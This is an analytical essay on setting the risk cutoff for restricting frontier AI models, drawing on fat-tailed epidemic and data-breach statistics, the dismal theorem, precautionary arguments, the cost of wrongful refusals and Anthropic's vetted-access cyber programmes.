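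### Deaths in past epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The average death toll was 4.9 million and the median 76,000. The Black Death killed an estimated 137.5 million people, about 39% of the total, and without it the average would be about 3 million. If a distribution has a finite mean, the largest event's share of the total shrinks towards zero as the record grows, but Cirillo and Taleb found no sign of this in their data.

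They knew that the mean couldn't be infinite, because no disease can kill more people than are alive. They therefore transformed the death tolls so that the world's population corresponded to infinity, fitted a power-law tail to the transformed figures and converted the result back. The fit used only epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, roughly 25 of the 72. They estimated a shape parameter of 1.62, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.62 (1/1.62). This method raised the average death toll for all epidemics from 4.9 million to 7 million.

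*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) discusses how a fat tail can arise even when the rate at which a disease spreads has a thin tail. Suppose an outbreak multiplies by e (about 2.7) a random number of times before it ends, and that this number follows an exponential distribution with an average of 2. The probability that the outbreak grows more than x-fold is then e^(−(ln x)/2), or 1/√x, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.5. If the average were 1, the exponent would be 1. The number of deaths is therefore extremely uncertain even when uncertainty about growth is moderate.

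Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, whose mean is always finite, fits them equally well. He simulated log-normal data and obtained the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean. A power law adequately described only the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. Its exponent also rose as he raised the threshold for inclusion, as would be expected if the data were log-normal.

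Corral's objection matters less for a developer than it might seem, because a finite mean can be as large, and depend as much on events that have never happened, as the capped mean of a power law. With his fitted parameters, the log-normal has a mean of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, though he does not calculate this himself. More than half of that mean comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist. Capping deaths at the world population reduces it to about 14 million, which is still twice Cirillo and Taleb's figure.

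*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) finds a similar exponent, about 0.71, in a second dataset and for a different quantity, intensity, which is deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The dataset covers 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 had known durations and death tolls. Intensity has no fixed upper limit, so the analysis did not need to assume one. The dataset excludes epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments ended, so the curve describes epidemics that ended without them and may overstate the intensity of a similar epidemic today.

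The same curve gives very different answers depending on how far one extends it. By interpolating within their data, Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now recurs about once in 400 years. In a conference abstract with the same title, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) also estimate that a pandemic killing most of humanity would recur in less than 12,000 years, assuming that a vaccine takes a year. Such a pandemic would be roughly 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the most extreme event in their record, so the data don't show whether the curve continues that far.

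### Stolen records and cyber losses

Cyber attacks offer more events to study, though most datasets count stolen personal records rather than financial damage. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, analysed 956 thefts and leaks of personal data reported between 2000 and 2008. Above about 70,000 records per event, the sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. An exponent this low means that total losses grow faster than time even if attacks don't become more frequent, because a longer period is more likely to include a huge one. Doubling the period typically multiplies the total by about 2.7.

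Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, used a larger dataset and found that the exponent had fallen from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. Breaches of more than 50,000 records made up less than a tenth of events but over 99% of the stolen records. They also found a maximum breach size of about 200 million records, which made the mean finite, and expected this maximum to grow by half in five years. Yahoo later disclosed that a 2013 intrusion, within the period they studied, had exposed about 3 billion accounts, some 15 times that maximum.

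Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, studied 2,253 breaches in the United States and found that neither their size nor their frequency had grown over ten years. Their dataset covered one country and included small breaches, while Wheatley and colleagues used events worldwide and modelled only large ones. This may partly explain why the two studies disagree. Edwards and colleagues tested more than 20 distributions, and a log-normal fitted best. They found that its tail was indistinguishable from Maillart and Sornette's power law. The log-normal also fitted less well above a million records, the range that matters most for the mean.

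Converting records into money adds further uncertainty. Using two published cost models, Edwards and colleagues estimated that American breaches over the following three years would cost $4 billion to $20 billion under one and $9 billion to $179 billion under the other. The conversion can also determine whether the mean is finite, which requires an exponent above 1. If damage grew with the square root of the number of records, an exponent of 0.7 for records would become 1.4 for damage.

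Chen and Wang cite two studies of money losses from cyber events that put the exponent at 0.6 to 0.7, similar to the figures for nuclear accidents. But financial data are scarce. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, could use only 3,792 of more than 132,000 cyber events, because the rest lacked a recorded loss or details of the company. If companies are more likely to disclose large losses, or to conceal embarrassing ones, the estimated tail will be wrong by an unknown amount.

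### How well data can separate the exponents

In the invented example, 100 events would be enough to tell the three exponents apart. The standard error of an exponent α estimated from n events is about α/√n, so with a true exponent of 0.5 and 100 events, it would be about 0.05. This assumes that one power law applies to every event from 1,000 deaths upwards and that the record is complete.

Real epidemics don't meet these conditions, so Cirillo and Taleb had to rely on about 25 large ones. Their shape parameter of 1.62 has a standard error of 0.52, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.6 to 2.6, or exponents from about 0.4 to 1.7. That range includes all three exponents in the table, whose cutoffs run from 0.2% to 77%. The data do favour fatter tails (lower exponents). If the error in the estimate follows a bell curve, an exponent of 0.5 is about four times as likely as 1.5, but only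 about 1.6 times as likely as 1.

Cirillo and Taleb tested their result by randomly changing every death toll by up to 20% and by deleting up to seven epidemics, and the estimate still pointed to an infinite mean. The result therefore doesn't depend on one doubtful historical figure, but it is still uncertain because there are so few large epidemics. They acknowledge in a footnote that more data might show the mean to be finite, although they would still distrust the sample average.

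A developer can't set the cutoff using only the exponent it thinks most probable, because the possibility of a fat tail largely determines the cutoff unless the developer can almost rule it out. Suppose the developer gives a 90% probability to an exponent of 1.5 (the thin tail) and 10% to an exponent of 0.5 (the fat tail). The expected number of deaths per event is then about 570,000, and the cutoff is 1.7%. The cutoff would be 77% for the thin tail alone and 0.2% for the fat tail alone.

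All these figures describe natural epidemics. Nobody has a record of epidemics caused with the help of AI. Their tail could be fatter, because someone would choose the pathogen to do harm, or thinner, because amateurs make mistakes. Past data can inform a judgement about the tail but can't replace it.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that uncertainty of this kind can overwhelm cost-benefit analysis altogether. His subject was climate change, and his result is known as the dismal theorem. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out the mathematics, which has four main steps:

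- **The value of consumption.** Let C be future consumption after climate damage, relative to consumption today. Weitzman assumes that an extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, someone whose consumption halves values an extra unit four times as much. As consumption approaches zero, the value rises without limit.
- **The quantity to calculate.** He asks how much consumption society would give up today for one extra unit that is certain to arrive in the future. The answer is the average of β × C^(−η), where β is a discount for time.
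- **An unknown spread.** The logarithm of consumption, ln C, has a known centre but an unknown spread, which people must estimate from a limited number of observations. Allowing for this uncertainty gives ln C a power-law tail, even if its distribution would be thin-tailed with a known spread. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number removes it.
- **The average.** Going down the tail, the value of an extra unit rises exponentially as ln C falls, while the probability falls only as a power. The value always wins in the end, so the average is infinite.

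Suppose η is 2 and the probability density of ln C falls with the tenth power of ln C's distance from zero. As consumption drops from a millionth of today's level to a trillionth, the density falls by a factor of about 1,000, but the value of an extra unit of consumption rises by a factor of a trillion.

To keep the average from being infinite, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, which he calls D, for death. The average is then finite, but it grows without limit as D approaches zero, so the result depends on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

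William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem requires very special assumptions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second assumption implies that society would give up almost everything it has to remove an arbitrarily small chance of losing everything, but people accept small risks of death every day for modest rewards.

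John Horowitz and Andreas Lange argued that Weitzman had calculated the value of only the first unit that society sets aside for the future. Once society has set aside some amount t for certain, future consumption can't fall below t, so the next unit is worth at most t^(−η), which is finite. Weitzman's theorem therefore shows that society should set aside something, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can still determine how much. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a safeguard that guarantees a minimum level of protection. Few AI safeguards do that. For example, the worst outcome can still happen when a filter stops 90% of attackers.

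In a 2013 review of the debate, Antony Millner thought that the objections to the fat tail and to the theorem's relevance for cost-benefit analysis applied only to Weitzman's original set-up, and that a broader version could meet them. He accepted the objection to unlimited losses, but it leaves open how bad a catastrophe is, so the disagreement becomes one about ethics rather than statistics. Some ways of combining individual preferences treat a catastrophe as infinitely bad for society even when it is only finitely bad for each person. Millner also thought standard welfare measures were poorly suited to disasters that change the size of the population, and he proposed one that gives catastrophes less weight.

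### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) go further than Weitzman in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They reject cost-benefit analysis for risks of ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be reversed, such as human extinction. They accept it for ordinary, local harm.

Taleb and colleagues argue that small risks of ruin accumulate with repetition. One exposure to a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin may seem reasonable, but after 10,000 exposures the chance of ruin is 63%, and it approaches certainty as the exposures continue. They also count the harm of ruin as infinite because ruin lasts forever. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected harm, which outweighs every finite benefit. They conclude that people who propose an activity with a suspected risk of ruin must show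 with near-certainty that it is safe.

"The Precautionary Principle" answers the common objection that such caution would stop people from crossing the road. A road accident kills a few people and doesn't spread, so it doesn't count as ruin. The paper would severely restrict genetically modified crops because they spread and cross-breed, but it could exempt nuclear power at a small enough scale.

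The argument from repetition depends on the risk staying roughly constant. If each exposure were half as dangerous as the one before, a series starting at 1 in 10,000 would never reach a total risk above 2 in 10,000. AI developers release models repeatedly, so they shouldn't judge each release in isolation. But defences can improve between releases, and whether they improve fast enough to limit the total risk is a factual question.

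A harder problem with the claim of infinite harm is that inaction can also lead to ruin. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, since each one carries some risk. A model that could help someone create a pandemic might also help scientists stop one. If enabling a pandemic and failing to stop one both count as infinitely bad, the expected harm is infinite either way, which gives no basis for choosing. Taleb and colleagues answer that removing a source of danger is usually wiser than adding a new intervention, because interventions have unexpected effects. But that is a reason to assign a higher probability to harm from the new technology, so their answer still depends on probabilities.

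They also need a way to ignore far-fetched dangers, so they treat some risks as having practically zero probability because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. This is sensible, but someone must still decide which risks are small enough to ignore, and that decision works much like a cutoff.

### The cutoff when losses have no limit

If the cost of a miss is infinite, the cutoff is zero, as it is under the strictest versions of the precautionary principle, and every model counts as dangerous. The critical likelihood ratio is also zero, so no test result would clear a model.

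The assumed tail strongly affects the cutoff well before the expected harm becomes infinite. On the earlier test, harmless models average 0 and dangerous ones 2. With a 10% prior and the error costs from the first table, an exponent of 1.5 gives a score cutoff of 2.7, so the developer would restrict only 0.3% of harmless models and miss 76% of dangerous ones. Changing only the exponent to 0.5 lowers the cutoff to −1.07, and the developer would restrict 86% of harmless models.

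If imperfect safeguards leave an infinite loss possible, the expected loss is infinite with or without them. The cost of a miss is the difference between these two expected losses, so it is undefined and cannot be used to set a cutoff.

Benefits can have fat tails too. A model might help to find a vaccine that saves 50 million lives, and a false alarm could delay it. If a is unlimited and b is not, the cutoff approaches 100% and no model counts as dangerous. If both are unlimited, the cutoff is undefined. Capping them gives a cutoff, but it depends on the caps. Suppose that harms and benefits are equally frequent, start at 1,000 lives and have an exponent of 0.5. If the developer caps both at 8 billion, the cutoff is 50%. If it lowers the cap on benefits to 80 million, the cutoff falls to 9%. A developer that gives only the harms a fat tail has therefore made much of its decision before testing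 the model.

### Caps, a price for extinction, and a separate tail

The simplest remedy is to cap the loss, which makes the mean finite. But if the exponent is below 1, the cap largely determines the mean. The table repeats the first example with different caps.

| Most deaths counted per event | Cutoff, exponent 1.5 | Cutoff, exponent 1 | Cutoff, exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 77% | 50% | 5.3% |
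| 800 million | 77% | 41% | 0.6% |
| 8 billion | 77% | 37% | 0.2% |

Raising the cap from 8 million to 8 billion lowers the cutoff thirtyfold with the fattest tail but makes no difference with a thin one. Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can give varying or misleading results. A cap is easiest to defend when it is a physical limit, such as the world's population. A cap at the worst event on record assumes that nothing worse can happen, an assumption that failed for data breaches.

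Even a cap of 8 billion deaths treats extinction as only the loss of everyone alive, so it is better to state openly what value extinction is given. At the $8.75 million per death that Righetti used for biology, 8 billion deaths come to $70,000 trillion, several hundred times the world's yearly output. Nobody could pay that, so the figure is useful only for valuing small changes in risk. If missing a dangerous model adds one in a million to the yearly chance of extinction, the expected harm is $70 billion a year. The cutoff is then 1.4% when a false alarm costs $1 billion. If the added chance is only one in a hundred million, the cutoff rises to 59%.

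People who also count future generations would assign a much larger loss to extinction, which would lower the cutoff further. Stating the figure explicitly doesn't settle that dispute, but it lets others see what the developer chose, and the formula works with any finite figure. It also shows that the probability of extinction needs as much scrutiny as the loss assigned to it.

The third remedy is to model the tail separately, as Cirillo and Taleb did. A developer can estimate ordinary harm from the many smaller events and extreme harm from a tail distribution, then add the two. In the example with an exponent of 0.5, events with up to a million deaths make up 97% of all events but contribute only about 31,000 to the mean of 5.7 million. Counting only these events, a developer would put the cost of a miss at about 310 deaths a year and the cutoff at about 25%. Adding the tail lowers the cutoff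 to 0.2%.

Modelling the tail separately can't make up for the missing data on large events, so the tail estimate is still an extrapolation. But errors in it are easier to spot when it is kept apart from the better-measured numbers. A developer could use a physical limit as the cap, state the loss it assigns to extinction, and publish the cutoff with and without the tail. In this example, a reader would see that the drop from 25% to 0.2% comes entirely from events with more than a million deaths, and could ask why the developer thinks those events are that likely.

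## Estimating what a false alarm costs

When the cutoff is small, doubling the cost of a false alarm nearly doubles the cutoff, so a developer needs a good estimate of this cost too. Some of the cost is easy to record, such as the computing bill for a filter. Much of the rest is work that people would have done with the model but didn't, which nobody records.

### Losses to society and losses to the developer

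A developer that restricts a harmless model can cause several kinds of loss.

| Loss | Who bears it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work that happens late or not at all, such as fixing software flaws or developing vaccines and diagnostic tests | Mostly people who never use the model | Flaws fixed per month of access; length of the delay times the yearly benefit |
| Ordinary work that filters interrupt | Users | Share of legitimate requests refused, times the cost of each refusal |
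| Later or narrower release | Users, and the developer through lost sales | What users would pay for the model, less what they would pay for the next best one |
| Computing, staff and outside testers for the safeguards | The developer | The company's accounts |

A developer's lost sales are a poor measure of what a false alarm costs society. Suppose a security firm would pay up to $50,000 a year for the developer's model and up to $40,000 for a rival's, and each is priced at $30,000. If the developer restricts its model, the firm buys the rival's and is $10,000 worse off. The developer loses $30,000 in revenue, but the rival gains the same amount. If the two models cost the same to run, society loses only $10,000, a third of the developer's lost sales.

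With defensive work, the error usually goes the other way. A company that fixes a flaw in its web browser protects all the browser's users, who pay nothing for the AI model that found the flaw. The company's willingness to pay for the model therefore reflects only its own share of the benefit.

### Refused requests and delayed research

To estimate how often a filter refuses legitimate requests, a developer can sample the blocked ones and ask specialists to judge them. The rate depends heavily on which requests are counted in the denominator. If a filter blocks one request in 1,000, and all the blocked requests are among the 1% that concern biology, the refusal rate is 0.1% overall but 10% for biology requests.

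The developer also needs to know what each wrongful refusal costs. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 200,000 biology requests a year, and each one wastes 15 minutes of a scientist's time at $60 an hour. The lost time costs $3 million a year. If one in 1,000 of these refusals also ends a project worth $100,000, that adds $20 million. The developer would have to ask users what they did after a refusal, since rewording a question costs much less than abandoning the work.

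The cost of delayed research is the length of the delay times the yearly benefit. If a vaccine would save 60,000 lives a year and a filter delays it by a month, 5,000 more people die. At the $8.75 million per death that Righetti used for epidemics, the loss is about $44 billion. If the filter has a 1% chance of causing such a delay, the expected loss is $440 million, well over a hundred times the cost of the wasted time. A sample of blocked requests would probably miss the one that mattered, so the developer would do better to ask vaccine laboratories which blocked topics they need.

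Both examples are invented. The cost that Anthropic reported for its biology filters covers only computing.

### What defenders did with early access

Cyber security offers more evidence, because Anthropic gave defenders a model that it withheld from the public. In April 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. The company also donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants.

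The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that participants had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several told the company that they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. By October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, participants had found 129,000 verified flaws of any severity, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500. About 33,000 were high or critical.

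Users remain exposed to a flaw until it is fixed, so fixes are a better measure of the benefit than discoveries. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reported over 9,300 patches by October. Counts for open-source software differ widely between EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), which gives Anthropic's own figures, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which gives those of a company that sells information about software flaws. The last column of the table shows each total divided by the number of months since the programme or tool began.

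| Where the flaws were | Found | Fixed | Fixed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' own systems and open-source software, to October | 134,500 | 9,300 | 1,550 |
| Open-source software, Anthropic's count, late November | 5,087 | 629 | 80 |
| Open-source software, VulnCheck's count, early November | 37,966 | 217 | 31 |
| Code of businesses using Anthropic's Claude Security tool, first three weeks | – | 2,100 | 3,000 |

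VulnCheck took its figures from Anthropic's public ledger, and its larger total probably includes findings that nobody has confirmed. The gap between 217 fixes and 629 is harder to explain. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixes in September. The ledger gained only 15 more in two months, so maintainers are unlikely to have fixed another 400 flaws in the next three weeks. The two counts probably define a fix differently. Anthropic said in May that it was likely undercounting fixes, because some maintainers fix flaws without a public notice.

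All these figures come from parties with a stake in them. Anthropic sells the model, and a large count of flaws makes it look powerful and useful. The October total comes from a survey of 33 organisations, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, an estimate outsiders can't check. VulnCheck sells a rival source of information about which flaws matter.

Businesses fixed flaws much faster than open-source projects, mainly because they were repairing their own code. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. They also spend time on reports that don't lead to a fix. VulnCheck counted about 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, and found that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. A developer should subtract this wasted effort from the benefit of access.

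The backlog can also lower the cost of a delay. At 1,550 fixes a month, participants and maintainers would need about 21 months to fix the 33,000 most serious flaws, even if they worked on nothing else. Taking the model away for a month would barely slow them down in the short run, unless the model was also writing the fixes or finding worse flaws than those already waiting. A developer that multiplied the flaws found per month by the length of the delay would therefore overstate the cost of a false alarm.

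It is also hard to separate the model's effect from everything else. Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"* (2026) notes that Microsoft fixed a record number of flaws in September, roughly 972, but some of those fixes would have happened anyway. A fairer measure would compare a company's fixes before and after it gained access to the model, and with those of similar companies that didn't have access. Mozilla came closest to this. It fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is only rough because the two models examined different versions.

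### Putting a value on the fixes

Anthropic has tentatively suggested that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year. If defenders' access to a model cut that by 1%, it would save $5 billion a year, and delaying that access by six months would cost $2.5 billion.

We can check this figure against the fixes. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them, or about 0.5%. If attackers would have used the same share of the 9,300 flaws that defenders fixed in six months, the fixes prevented attacks on about 42 flaws. Those attacks would have had to cause about $60 million of damage per flaw to total $2.5 billion. A few flaws lead to far more damage, but most lead to far less, so a 1% reduction looks optimistic for this set of fixes. The 0.5% may be too low, though, because attackers had less chance to use flaws that defenders fixed first.

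These figures describe a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, so they measure what defenders lose when an alarm is correct. A model below the capability threshold would find fewer flaws, so defenders would lose less if it were restricted. Claude Security is a closer guide to the losses from a false alarm, because businesses used it with Opus 4.7, which is publicly available.

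Confusing the cost to defenders of restricting a harmless model with the cost of restricting a dangerous one can change the cutoff a great deal. Suppose safeguards cost 1 to run and prevent 100 of damage if the model is dangerous, and restricting the model costs defenders 4 if it is harmless and 20 if it is dangerous. A false alarm then costs 1 + 4 = 5. A miss costs 100 − 1 − 20 = 79, because leaving the model unrestricted avoids the cost of the safeguards and the loss to defenders. The cutoff is 5/(5 + 79), or 6%. A developer that also used 20 for the harmless model would get 21/(21 + 79), or 21%, and would leave many dangerous models unrestricted.

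### When a similar model is available elsewhere

Defenders who lose access to one model may be able to use another, and so may attackers. If both can switch, restricting the model loses less benefit and prevents less harm, so the cutoff can rise or fall.

Suppose the safeguards cost 2, the lost benefit is 8 and the harm prevented is 200, and the costs are the same whether or not the model is dangerous. The cutoff is then (2 + 8)/200, or 5%. The table shows how the cutoff changes when defenders and attackers can each make up part of their loss by using other models.

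| Share of the benefit that defenders can get elsewhere | Share of the harm that attackers can do anyway | Cost of a false alarm | Harm prevented | Cutoff (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| 80% | 20% | 3.6 | 160 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| 90% | 90% | 2.8 | 20 | 14% |
| 20% | 80% | 8.4 | 40 | 21% |

Even when defenders and attackers can replace the same share, the cutoff rises, because the developer still has to pay for the safeguards.

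In April 2026 there was apparently no close substitute for Mythos Preview. Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many flaws with Opus 4.6 as with Mythos Preview. The gap was even wider for attackers: Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship model managed two, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. If defenders could get 10% of the benefit elsewhere and attackers could do 1% of the harm by other means, the cutoff in the example would fall from 5% to 4.6%. However, Firefox is only one program, and Anthropic acknowledged in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

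Substitutes improve with time. VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations* reported Anthropic's estimate that such abilities could become more common within six to twelve months. If so, a restriction would prevent harm for only about that long, and the developer should count both the harm and the lost benefit over that period instead of the model's whole life. Over six months, the lost benefit in the example is 4 and the harm prevented is 100. If the 2 for safeguards is a one-off expense, the cutoff is 6%.

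This sum also leaves out a gain from restricting a dangerous model while still letting defenders use it. Any flaw they fix during those months stays fixed when rival models arrive, so the restriction reduces the harm from those models too. Counting this gain raises the cost of a miss and lowers the cutoff.

A developer can use its rivals as an excuse not to restrict its own model. If three companies have equally dangerous models, a company that restricts only its own prevents little harm. Each may therefore decide against restrictions, which leaves attackers with three models to choose from. A regulator that could restrict all three at once would prevent the full harm, so it would set a much lower cutoff. Companies that take their rivals' plans as fixed may all be setting their cutoffs too high.

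### Access for vetted users

A developer can reduce the cost of a false alarm by restricting a model for the public while keeping it open to vetted users. Suppose fully restricting a harmless model would cost 10, all of it lost benefit, and a miss would cost 190. The cutoff is 10/(10 + 190), or 5%. If access for vetted users keeps 80% of the benefit, the cost of a false alarm falls to 2 and the cutoff to 2/(2 + 190), or just over 1%. At a 3% probability of danger, the developer should restrict the model if it can exempt vetted users, and otherwise leave it open.

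The cutoff falls almost fivefold here because it was already low. If a false alarm and a miss each cost 100, the same programme would lower the cutoff from 50% to 17%, only a threefold drop.

The programme has its own costs, and some approved users may misuse the model or lose control of their accounts. If checking and monitoring applicants cost 3, the cutoff in the first example would be 5/195, or 2.6%. If checking and monitoring cost nothing but misuse reduced the cost of a miss by a tenth, the cutoff would be 2/173, or 1.2%, so a little misuse changes the cutoff less than an expensive programme does.

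Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider Cyber Verification Program in October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three levels of access. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and investigating break-ins. Red Team Access adds attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Specialized Access is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight control, and Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government. OpenAI runs a similar programme, according to The Hacker News (2026).

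Anthropic tested how much each level unlocks. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated cyber operations, each with five attempts.

| Access | Attempts that the filters blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The operations in the test are attacks, so the results mainly show how much help an attacker would get at each level. Someone who stole a Defense account would have about an eighth of the success of someone with a Red Team account. But attacks are also the legitimate work of companies that test their clients' security, and an ordinary account would be useless for that work. To find out how much of the benefit to defenders Defense Access keeps, Anthropic would need to run the same experiment on defensive tasks, such as analysing malware or confirming that a reported flaw is real. With both results,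 a developer could estimate the loss to defenders and the harm prevented at each level.

Whether a programme keeps 80% of the benefit also depends on who gets in. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says Anthropic may refuse an organisation whose identity it can't confirm, one that a government might compel to hand over access, or one that mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Approved users need separate permission to do security work for customers, and Anthropic isn't yet reviewing applications from companies that want to build products on the model, such as a scanner that customers run themselves. Small firms that can't do their own security work are therefore likely to benefit less than the large ones that joined first.

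Waiting for approval also loses some of the benefit of access, though probably not much. Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days. Reviews for Red Team Access may take a few weeks, but qualifying organisations can use Defense Access in the meantime. A two-week wait loses about 4% of a year's benefit. Money can be a larger obstacle for volunteers, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a further $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. The credits are part of the programme's cost, but their value at list prices probably overstates what Anthropic spends.

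### Kaivanto's doubts about general-purpose models

Kaivanto doubts that anyone can identify these costs for a general-purpose model, partly because of who will use it. Some users will misuse it by accident and others on purpose, criminals may hijack careless users' accounts, and copies can cross borders. He thinks the costs can be identified for a particular application, such as a medical device that uses AI. He concludes that regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets companies try out a product on a small scale for a limited time, suit applications but not the models themselves.

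His argument is strongest when a developer considers withholding a model entirely. The loss from a false alarm then includes every use people would have made of the model, from writing software to teaching. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, the public lost all of these uses along with the dangerous ones, and a count of fixed flaws would not measure that loss.

Most safeguards are much narrower. Anthropic's cyber filters still let every user review code, fix known problems, look for flaws in their own source code and sort security alerts, but may interrupt malware analysis or tests of whether a flaw is exploitable. The cost of a false alarm is the difference between two losses, so uses that the filter leaves alone cancel out, and the developer only needs to estimate the value of the work that the filter blocks. Following Kaivanto's own advice to choose a specific intervention before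 estimating any costs therefore addresses much of his objection.

The objection still partly holds within a narrow field. Nobody can list in advance the discoveries that a biology filter might delay, and a rare one could be worth more than all the others combined. Filters also make mistakes outside their field, though a developer can measure those mistakes by sampling.

Narrow safeguards can create hazards of their own, and Kaivanto shows where to count them. In his refrigerant example, he counts the old chemicals' effect on global warming in the two outcomes where regulators leave them in use, and the replacements' effect in the two where regulators phase the old ones out. For a cyber filter, one such hazard is that frustrated defenders may switch to a model that nobody monitors. Another is that the vetted programme generally requires participants to let Anthropic keep their data so that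 it can look for misuse, and a store of security teams' data could attract thieves.

Suppose a false alarm costs 2 and a miss costs 100, and the safeguards create a hazard that costs 3 whether or not the model is dangerous. The cost of a false alarm rises to 5 and the cost of a miss falls to 97, so the cutoff rises from 2% to 4.9%. A hazard that is small compared with the harm from a miss can more than double the cutoff.

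Kaivanto also expects interest groups to dispute the values that go into the formula, and the two counts of open-source fixes suggest he is right. He sees sandboxes as a way for companies and regulators to discover the costs by trying a product under supervision. Anthropic's programmes for defenders work much like sandboxes, with a limited group of users, close monitoring and one field of use, but the company runs them and reports the results itself. A regulator that wanted better estimates could collect the same data directly from participants and ask the organisations that Anthropic turned down what they did instead.

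## Fixed limits on risk as an alternative to weighing costs

Outside AI, many regulators decide in advance how much risk the public should tolerate and require companies to stay below that level, instead of weighing the costs of error each time they judge a dangerous product. Such a limit, called a risk threshold, specifies a probability and severity of harm, while a capability threshold specifies something a model can do. The approach may appeal to people who share Kaivanto's doubts about general-purpose models, because a developer can compare a model with a fixed limit without estimating the cost of a false alarm.

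### Tolerated risks in aviation and nuclear power

US aviation guidance allows a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. At that rate, an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would have such a failure about once in 330,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 airliners about once in 33 years. UK nuclear regulation treats the risk that a plant kills a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

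Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of GovAI give these examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They also describe a rule that many industries apply to risks between an upper and a lower limit. Operators must make these risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which typically means adding safety measures until the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Costs therefore count between the limits but can't justify a risk above the upper one. Critics call the rule vague. If a regulator took "grossly disproportionate" to mean ten times the benefit, the 1% cutoff in the biology example would fall to about 0.1%.

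Regulators often choose their limits by copying other industries. Many limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year, but their limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Some regulators look instead at risks that people already accept, such as driving. Few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Maritime regulators did one, using aviation data to work out how much benefit, measured by company revenue, should accompany each death. Koessler and colleagues note that revenue may miss many of AI's benefits, such as scientific advances.

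Some limits are stricter for larger accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, divided by N². The limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people is thus 10,000 times lower than for one that kills ten. For an epidemic that kills a million people, the same formula gives 1 in a million billion. Righetti's estimates imply that, even without any new AI system, the risk of a deliberate epidemic on that scale is hundreds of billions of times higher than that limit.

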